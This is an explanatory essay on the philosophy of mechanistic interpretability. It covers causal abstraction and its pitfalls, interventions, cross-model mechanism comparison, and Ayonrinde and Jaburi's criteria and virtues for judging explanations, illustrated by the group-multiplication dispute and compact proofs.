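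Linear maps can mislead too. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine a language model that correctly makes verbs agree with their subjects in number. They add one neuron that records the subject's gender, as −1 for "man" and +1 for "woman", but has no outgoing connections, so the model never uses it. A linear map can define a "feature" that lies diagonally between this neuron and the direction that controls the verb's number. If a researcher copies this feature from a sentence about a woman into one about a man, the difference of 2 in gender shifts the activations by 1 along each of the two axes. The shift along the number axis may turn "is" into "are". Gender then seems to control the verb, although it has no such role in the model.

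The problem also arises in practice. Sutter, Yao and colleagues found such features in two tasks, grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. They conclude that matching an algorithm under intervention is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful account.

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem. They compare it to older arguments by Hilary Putnam and John Searle, who held that on a loose enough definition physical systems implement computations trivially. Geiger, Harding and Icard hold that a network really does implement every algorithm that some map reveals, since each map gives a researcher a way to control the network. But an implementation explains little unless it helps predict what the network will do in new cases. For example, if a child compares pairs of shapes and faces by judging sameness, the child should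 also be able to compare pairs of arrows.

One of Sutter and colleagues' own results supports this emphasis on new cases. An alignment map they trained on sentences with one set of names had low accuracy on sentences with another set. Researchers should therefore test a map on inputs that differ substantially from those used to fit it. This wouldn't catch every spurious feature, because the idle gender neuron would also respond correctly to new nouns. A simpler check, replacing "man" with "woman" in the text, would catch it because the verb doesn't change. Real cases may be less clear-cut, since it is hard to define when two directions in a network operate independently.

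### What a passed test shows

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, separate several claims that are easy to confuse. In the adding network, they would come to this:

| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The information is present | A separate classifier can read $a + b$ from the S neurons |
| The network uses it | Changing the stored value changes the output |
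| The neurons have a specific causal role | Changing the stored value from 3 to 9 raises the output by exactly 6 |
| The mechanism has a specific organisation | Further interventions show where $c$ joins the sum and whether other neurons also store $a + b$ |

The gap between the first two claims limited the study of nested sums, where being able to read a value from the network did not prove that the network used it.

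Inferring a component's causal role from its causal relevance is difficult because intervening on one component also changes what others do. When researchers ablate (switch off) attention heads, the components of a language model that move information between positions in the text, later components partly compensate for the loss. This *self-repair* varies in degree from input to input. A small effect may therefore mean that a head does little or that other components are compensating for its absence.

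A large effect can also be misleading. Hu and colleagues describe experiments on zebra finches in which suddenly silencing a brain region disrupted singing immediately, but permanently damaging it caused only a temporary deficit. The sudden silencing had disrupted singing by disturbing downstream circuits.

Interchange interventions give better evidence of a causal role than ablation because they test whether the network gives the particular wrong answer that the hypothesis predicts, and a network that is merely disturbed is unlikely to output exactly 12. But the predicted answer may not appear even when the hypothesis is nearly right. If the adding network keeps a second copy of $a + b$ and relies on it when the copies disagree, swapping the first copy will leave the output at 6, and the output will change to 12 only if both copies are swapped.

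Neuroscientists used the same reasoning to study a mouse brain region that prepares movements and has one half in each hemisphere. The preparatory activity recovered quickly when they briefly silenced one half, but when they silenced both, it had not recovered by the end of the delay before the movement. This suggests that either half can maintain the activity and help restore the other, which neither experiment would have shown alone.

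### One network, several descriptions

Williams and colleagues argue that a network has no single correct decomposition, although some interpretability researchers hope to carve networks "at their joints". Biologists study ecosystems, organs, cells and molecules without treating any one level as the true one. The best way to divide up a network likewise depends on whether a researcher wants to control its outputs, understand how it generalises or detect deception. Williams and colleagues see causal abstraction as support for this pluralism, since it allows accurate descriptions of one network at several levels of detail.

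The argument is convincing for descriptions at different levels, because "the network computes $a + b$ first" and "these neurons combine their inputs in a certain way" can both be true and useful. It is less convincing for rival descriptions at the same level, such as "$a + b$ first" and "$b + c$ first". These predict different results for the same intervention on the same neurons, and a difference in purpose doesn't remove that conflict. Work by Méloux and colleagues, which Sutter and colleagues cite, shows that many algorithms can align with one network. This could mean that several descriptions are equally good or that the tests are too weak to tell them apart.

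Other differences between descriptions don't matter. In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) study cases where each concept corresponds to a block of several coordinates. They prove that re-describing each block internally in any reversible way, and rearranging the coordinates, preserves every constructive abstraction built on the blocks, as long as one keeps track of which coordinates belong to which concept. Any other re-description breaks at least one such abstraction.

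The adding network shows why mixing blocks causes trouble. Suppose we describe it by the pair ($S + c$, $c$) instead of ($S$, $c$). No information is lost, but "set $S$ to 9" now means "set the first coordinate to 9 plus whatever $c$ is", which no longer overwrites one part with a fixed value. The coordinates inside a block can be arbitrary even when the block is not. This fits a finding, cited by Hu and colleagues, that separately trained sparse autoencoders may learn different individual features that occupy the same subspaces.

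### Causal or constitutive?

In causal abstraction, the link between the S neurons and the value of $S$ is constitutive, not causal. For $S$ to be 9 is for those neurons to be in a certain state, so a researcher who overwrites them also changes $S$. Causal relations hold within each level: earlier neurons affect later ones, and $S$ and $c$ determine the total. The translation $\pi$ connects the levels but isn't a causal process.

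This raises a problem that philosophers of mechanism have debated about *interlevel experiments*, in which a scientist intervenes on a part and observes the whole, or the reverse. Carl Craver treats a part as constitutively relevant when, roughly, changing the part changes what the whole does, and vice versa. But Woodward's definition of a cause requires everything else to stay fixed, and nobody can change $S$ while holding fixed the neurons that make it up. Any intervention on the whole also changes some of its parts, so it can't be an ordinary test of whether one causes the other.

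Some mechanists reply that these experiments trace causes at a single level, from the input through the parts to the output, and that scientists infer constitution from the parts' place on that path. Interchange interventions fit this reading well, because the researcher overwrites neurons and observes the network's output, using the high-level model only to predict that output. The evidence is therefore causal, but the conclusion that these neurons make up $S$ also depends on the translation. If the alignment map is unrestricted, that conclusion is poorly supported, because such a map can supply a translation for almost any conclusion.

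### Comparing mechanisms across models

Kästner and Crook hope that findings about one model will transfer to others, which requires a way to tell whether two models work the same way. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a test that doesn't require knowing the mechanism. They count two interpretations as equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other.

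Nobody can list every such model, so Sun and Toneva approximate by making variants of each model. They alter components outside the circuit that performs the task, which should leave the mechanism intact. Then they check whether a model's internal representations resemble those of its own variants more than those of the other model. If the two models share a mechanism, a model's own variants should be the closer match only about half the time, and the score, called *congruity*, is close to 1. If a model's own variants are nearly always closer, the score is close to 0.

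They first tried this on a task where they knew the answer, deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six solutions by hand, four based on sorting and two on counting, and generated 100 variants of each. Variants of the same solution had high congruity with one another. The sorting solutions averaged 0.43 with one another, but only 0.01 with the counting solutions.

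Sun and Toneva compared models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families on the task of naming the recipient. Models from the same family had an average congruity of at least 0.73, compared with 0.13 for models from different families. Earlier circuit studies had also found that the two families solve the task differently. If such results hold up, researchers could study a Pythia model with 160 million parameters and apply what they learn about this task to one with 2.8 billion. But the method relies on correctly identifying which components are irrelevant. Two of the Pythia models also resembled GPT-2 models more than expected, and Sun and Toneva can't yet explain why.

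## Ayonrinde and Jaburi on what makes a mechanistic explanation valid and good

Many descriptions of a network can pass the same causal tests, so researchers need other reasons to prefer one over another. Ayonrinde and Jaburi address this problem in two 2025 papers. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, they set out which explanations belong to the field, and in a companion paper they discuss what makes some of these better than others.

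### Explanations inside the network

A network that does well on new inputs must have picked up regularities in its training data. Regularities allow compression. For example, someone who knows a pendulum's equation and starting position doesn't need a table of its position at each moment. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conclude that a network that generalises already contains an implicit explanation of its behaviour, in the form of computations over learned representations. They call the idealised version the "ur-explanation" and think researchers should try to extract it instead of inventing a story that fits the outputs.

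They accordingly define *explanatory faithfulness* as the extent to which the intermediate states an explanation gives for each layer match the model's own, over some range of inputs. Behavioural faithfulness requires only matching outputs. In the network that adds three numbers, "$a + b$ first" and "$b + c$ first" both predict every total correctly, but if the network computes $a + b$ first, only the first explanation is explanatorily faithful.

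The definition is harder to apply than it looks, because an explanation usually specifies a value, such as 9, while the network contains a pattern of activations. Comparing the two requires a translation, and the work on causal abstraction showed that an unrestricted translation can make almost any explanation match.

### Four conditions and what they exclude

Ayonrinde and Jaburi count an explanation as valid mechanistic interpretability only if it meets four conditions:

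| Condition | What it requires | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Model-level | It explains the outputs of the network itself | Explanations of a larger system, including its prompts, tools and sampling method |
| Ontic | It refers to real entities in the model | Useful rules of thumb and fictions |
| Causal-mechanistic | It gives a continuous chain of causes from input to output | Correlations, statements of purpose and appeals to a general law alone |
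| Falsifiable | It makes predictions that could fail | Accounts that fit any result |

This boundary is narrower than Kästner and Crook's, which depends on a coordinated research strategy and includes representation engineering. Finding a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a concept doesn't explain how the model computes or uses the concept. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore place concept-based interpretability outside the field, along with attempts to explain a model by reading its chain of thought. They add that such work may still be useful, including as an input to mechanistic research.

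Read strictly, the causal-mechanistic condition also excludes much of what people call mechanistic interpretability. A sparse autoencoder describes activations at one point in a network, and a typical circuit leaves part of the behaviour unexplained. The definition describes the field's aim better than its results so far.

The model-level condition limits how useful an explanation is in practice, because people deal with AI systems, not models alone. An explanation of one model may not be enough to predict what happens when the model calls tools or works with other agents. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept this limit and say that the field settled on models for historical reasons. A causal-mechanistic study of whole systems would be possible.

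### Real parts, chosen by an interpreter

"Ontic" means something slightly different here than it does to the new mechanists, for whom the ontic view is that the mechanism itself does the explaining. Ayonrinde and Jaburi require that the things an explanation mentions exist. The claim that the aether pushed a bottle, which pushed a pen off the desk, describes a chain of causes, but it fails as an explanation because there is no aether.

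However, Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that the best explanation depends on who wants it. It is *value-laden* because someone who needs guarantees about a safety-critical system requires more precision than someone who only wants to steer a model. It is also *theory-laden* because interpreters bring their own concepts and assumptions. A researcher who uses a sparse autoencoder has already assumed that features are sparse and linear, even though the method seems purely data-driven.

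The dependence on values is easy to reconcile with the ontic condition. A surgeon and a molecular biologist want different descriptions of the heart, but its valves are real in both cases. The dependence on theory is harder to reconcile, because a researcher's assumptions affect which parts they find. If two kinds of autoencoder produce different features, researchers need evidence from another source to tell which features are real.

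Ayonrinde and Jaburi answer with the "no miracles" argument. Hilary Putnam and others used it to defend scientific realism, arguing that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories weren't at least roughly true. Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply it first to networks, which predict new data so well that their representations probably correspond to things in the world. They then apply it to researchers' explanations. If an explanation successfully predicts the activations at each layer, and these activations behave as representations under intervention, the explanation probably approximates the ur-explanation.

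The second application depends on the claim that success would otherwise be surprising. Sutter and colleagues used non-linear maps to match an algorithm almost perfectly to untrained language models, so success with such flexible maps is unsurprising. The argument is much stronger when the explanation is simple and the researcher had little freedom to adjust it. Even then, it doesn't establish Ayonrinde and Jaburi's view that the ur-explanation is unique, because descriptions at several levels of detail could all be roughly true.

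### Concepts that people may never grasp

A machine can use concepts that a human interpreter doesn't understand. Some of these are merely unfamiliar, like the one behind InceptionV1's high-low frequency detectors. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call a concept *alien* if the model relies on it and no explanation could make it comprehensible to people.

The *strong principle of explanatory optimism* is that people can understand everything that matters to the behaviour of an intelligence within some "explanatory complexity class", though they may need plenty of time, memory aids and a good concise explanation. The *weak principle* is that they can understand most of what matters. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare this to the universality of computers. Any Turing machine can simulate any other, and perhaps any mind of a certain kind can likewise understand any other of that kind.

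Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer both principles as conjectures and give no arguments for them. They also leave the complexity class undefined, so nobody can yet say what would refute either principle. They say that the field needs at least the weak principle, and that researchers should consider changing direction if it is false. Anyone who wants to understand a whole model does need it, but more limited aims don't require it. Anthropic's researchers, for example, could suppress a model's awareness of being tested without understanding most of the model. Conversely, even if the weak principle is true, a rare but dangerous behaviour could fall in the part that people can't understand.

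### Two accounts of one network

Researchers can disagree even about explanations that seem valid. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) open *Evaluating Explanations* with a dispute about small networks that combine permutations. A permutation of five items is one of the 120 ways to rearrange them. The network's task is what mathematicians call group multiplication. It receives two permutations and must output the single permutation that has the same effect as applying one after the other.

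Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that the network turns the permutations $a$ and $b$ into matrices $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$ and multiplies them to get $\rho(ab)$. It then scores each possible answer $c$ by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of $\rho(abc^{-1})$, which is largest when $c = ab$. In the network they studied most closely, two families of matrices accounted for 84.8% of the variance in the output scores, and removing the rest did not harm the network's performance.

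Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated the set-up and came to a different conclusion. They found neurons that rule out positions. One such neuron adds a number that depends on the first permutation to a number that depends on the second, and the two cancel exactly when the combined permutation puts item 5 in position 1. If the neuron fires, item 5 must be somewhere else. There are 25 pairs of an item and a position, and together they identify the answer. (The name comes from "cosets", the sets of permutations that a neuron treats alike.)

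Both teams had tested their accounts by intervening on the network. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, later repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network they knew the coset account could not fit. They still got results in the same direction, so these interventions were only weak evidence for the account.

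Wu and colleagues found a structure that both teams had missed. It involves five evenly spaced points in four dimensions. Every permutation of five items corresponds to a matrix that rearranges these points. Each neuron works with a pair of the points, and a full circuit has neurons for all 25 pairs. Chughtai and colleagues were right that the neurons encode matrices, and Stander and colleagues were right that a neuron gives the same value to all permutations that move its point to the same place. But neither team had fully explained how the neurons work together to produce the answer.

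The new account also explains why networks learned one family of four-by-four matrices much more often than another of the same size, which had been a puzzle. Wu and colleagues point out that the first family needs a set of only five points, and so 25 neurons, whereas the second needs ten points and 100 neurons.

### The virtues

Ayonrinde and Jaburi use a list of *explanatory virtues* to explain why one account, such as the third, is better than others. These virtues are properties that give us reason to think an explanation is more likely to be true. They draw the list from four traditions in the philosophy of science.

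The Bayesian virtues concern probability. The accuracy of an explanation $E$ is the probability it gives to the observed data $\mathbf{x}$. Co-explanation measures how much better it predicts the observations together than one at a time:

$$\text{Acc}(E) = P(\mathbf{x}\mid E) \qquad\qquad \text{CoEx}(E) = \log \frac{P(\mathbf{x}\mid E)}{\prod_i P(x_i\mid E)}$$

Suppose a researcher switches off a component and two tasks fail. One explanation is that both tasks depend on the same mechanism. Under this explanation, each failure has a probability of 0.5, and the probability of both is 0.4. If the failures were independent, the probability of both would be 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The co-explanation is therefore log(0.4/0.25), or about 0.47 using natural logarithms. Induction heads are a real example of co-explanation, since models reuse them for many tasks.

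Thomas Kuhn's list adds consistency, simplicity and *fruitfulness*, which means successfully predicting data the explainer didn't have. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish several kinds of simplicity. One can count the entities in an explanation, or measure its description length, $\text{DL}(E) = |E|_B$, the number of bits needed to state it given background knowledge $B$.

How simplicity is measured matters for sparse autoencoders. Researchers usually count a description as simple if few features are active, which favours larger dictionaries of narrower features. But specifying each feature takes more bits when the dictionary is larger. In a simplified example, naming five features from a dictionary of 4,096 takes 5 × 12 = 60 bits, while naming four from a dictionary of about a million takes 4 × 20 = 80, so the description with fewer active features is longer. Ayonrinde and Jaburi report that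 judging autoencoders by description length avoids unwanted splitting of features and gives a principled way to choose the dictionary's size.

From the physicist David Deutsch they take the idea that a good explanation is *hard to vary*. The Greeks explained winter by the sadness of Demeter while her daughter was in the underworld. This is falsifiable, and the Australian summer falsifies it, but one could replace the characters without changing the predictions. The tilt of the Earth's axis can't be swapped out so easily. Formally, an explanation is hard to vary if it is at a local maximum of

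$$\text{hv}(E) = \log \text{Acc}(E) - k(E)$$

where $k$ measures complexity. In other words, no small edit improves the balance between accuracy and simplicity. The formula doesn't capture the idea perfectly. Swapping Demeter for another goddess changes neither term, so it counts against the myth only if the maximum has to be strict, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't specify.

The last virtue, *nomologicity*, is an appeal to general laws. Citing a law can improve a mechanistic explanation, but a law alone is not a mechanistic explanation.

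### A valid explanation that is no good

The bank could "explain" a refused loan by printing every multiplication and addition that its network performed on the application. This computational trace meets all four conditions for validity and is perfectly faithful, because every intermediate state is the network's own. But it compresses nothing and treats each applicant separately. It is also easy to vary, since slightly changing one weight usually makes little difference. Ayonrinde and Jaburi regard simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary as the most important virtues for choosing between explanations, and they judge that the trace has none of them.

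Their verdict on the trace's fruitfulness is debatable. A record of past calculations predicts nothing new, but anyone who also has the weights can run the network on a new applicant and predict the score exactly. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define fruitfulness as the probability of unseen data given the explanation, so an explanation that included the weights would be perfectly fruitful. The main objection to the trace is that it isn't simple.

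### Scoring four methods

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also rate four methods by how well they take account of each virtue. One of them, clustering, groups similar inputs or activations and uses a typical member of each group to predict how the model treats the rest. Some of their judgements are:

| Method | Causal-mechanistic? | Uses general laws? | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering | No | No | Testable, with adjustable simplicity | Usually inaccurate for complex models |
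| Sparse autoencoders | Partly | No | One dictionary covers many activations | Some features barely affect the output |
| Circuits | Yes | No | Researchers test them by intervention | Little attention to how circuits relate |
| Compact proofs | Yes | Partly | Reward accuracy and simplicity together | No known way to scale them up |

Compact proofs, which do well in this comparison, are a way of evaluating explanations that researchers have found by other means. Jason Gross and colleagues applied the approach in 2024 to networks that find the largest of four numbers, and found that more faithful explanations led to tighter guarantees and shorter proofs. Wu and colleagues used it to compare the accounts of group multiplication. Their program works as follows:

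1. It builds an idealised network that follows the proposed explanation exactly.
2. It calculates by how much the right answer beats its nearest rival in the idealised network.
3. It calculates the most by which the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones.
4. It counts the inputs for which the lead is larger than the possible difference. The real network must be right about these.

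A false explanation can't inflate the guarantee, because the program checks the idealised network against the real one. A good explanation saves work. Checking the real network directly requires running all 14,400 pairs of permutations, but the account with the five points implies that the idealised network treats all pairs alike, so one run is enough to check the idealised network.

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks. Direct checking took 2.20 seconds on average and confirmed that the networks were 100% accurate. The program based on Wu and colleagues' own account took 0.75 seconds and guaranteed an average accuracy of 50.4%. The guarantee was near 100% for roughly half the networks and zero for most of the others. Inspection showed that 45 of the networks departed from the account in identifiable ways, and the average guarantee for the remaining 55 was 91.7%. The coset account never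 gave a guarantee above zero.

The failures are useful because they showed Wu and colleagues that they didn't understand some of their networks. But a guarantee of zero doesn't refute an explanation. The coset account, for example, correctly describes the neurons, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge they may have been too pessimistic in turning it into a proof.

Nobody knew in 2025 how to get informative guarantees for much larger models, where features overlap and add noise. A worst-case proof has to allow for all the small errors at once, and their total can easily exceed the margin by which the model favors the right answer. The group task also has a short list of inputs with an exact answer for each, unlike most uses of a language model.

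### How far the framework settles disputes

The ratings are Ayonrinde and Jaburi's own judgement. They publish a rubric so others can repeat the exercise, but a rater must still judge, for instance, whether a method places "moderate emphasis" on something. Jaburi also worked on compact proofs, so ratings by people with no stake in that method would be more persuasive.

Adding up the ticks would be a mistake in any case, because the virtues overlap. The logarithm of accuracy equals the sum of co-explanation and "descriptiveness", which measures how well an explanation predicts each observation separately, so counting all three would count the same success twice. Being hard to vary likewise combines accuracy with simplicity.

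Other virtues conflict, as when a circuit with fewer parts is simpler but may explain less of the behaviour. Ayonrinde and Jaburi recommend looking for explanations that can't be improved on one virtue without getting worse on another, and they let researchers choose among these according to their goals. This is sensible, but researchers with different goals could apply the framework correctly and still prefer different explanations.

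The most basic question is why the virtues should indicate truth. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's answer relies largely on the philosopher Samuel Schindler's 2018 book *Theoretical Virtues in Science*. Fruitfulness is clearly connected to truth, since a false explanation will often fail on new data. Simplicity is a less certain sign of truth for networks, because training doesn't aim at a mechanism that people can describe briefly. The hand-made curve circuit, for example, was simpler to describe than the original but less robust.

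New observations of the weights did more than the explanatory virtues to resolve the dispute over group multiplication. These virtues help explain why the resulting account is better. It unifies two sets of findings, explains the puzzle about matrices and supports a guarantee.

### The call for general laws

Ayonrinde and Jaburi worry that researchers who catalogue a model's features may be like biologists who name every beetle in an ecosystem without learning how the species evolved or interact. They want the field to look for general principles, and say that sciences with laws to test have tended to progress faster.

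Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, argue that such principles are starting to appear. They propose a "learning mechanics" that would be the physics of deep learning, with mechanistic interpretability as its biology. One example is the sharpness of the loss surface, which measures how steeply a network's error curves as its weights change. In full-batch gradient descent, which uses the whole training set for every update, sharpness typically rises to about $2/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the step size, and then stays near that value. This holds for several kinds of network, and researchers can partly explain it mathematically.

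A law like this doesn't specify what a particular neuron detects. Simon and colleagues accept that their theory will be too low-level to answer questions about meaning by itself, and they describe interpretability as still largely qualitative. The two kinds of work could combine in findings like Wu and colleagues' explanation of the matrix puzzle, which traces a general pattern in what networks learn to the number of neurons each circuit needs.

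Laws of learning could also help researchers choose alignment maps in causal abstraction. Researchers who use linear maps currently have to assume that networks encode the relevant variables linearly. If a theory of training could predict when this is true, they would have a principled reason to use only linear maps in those cases. Simon and colleagues list deriving such assumptions as an open problem.
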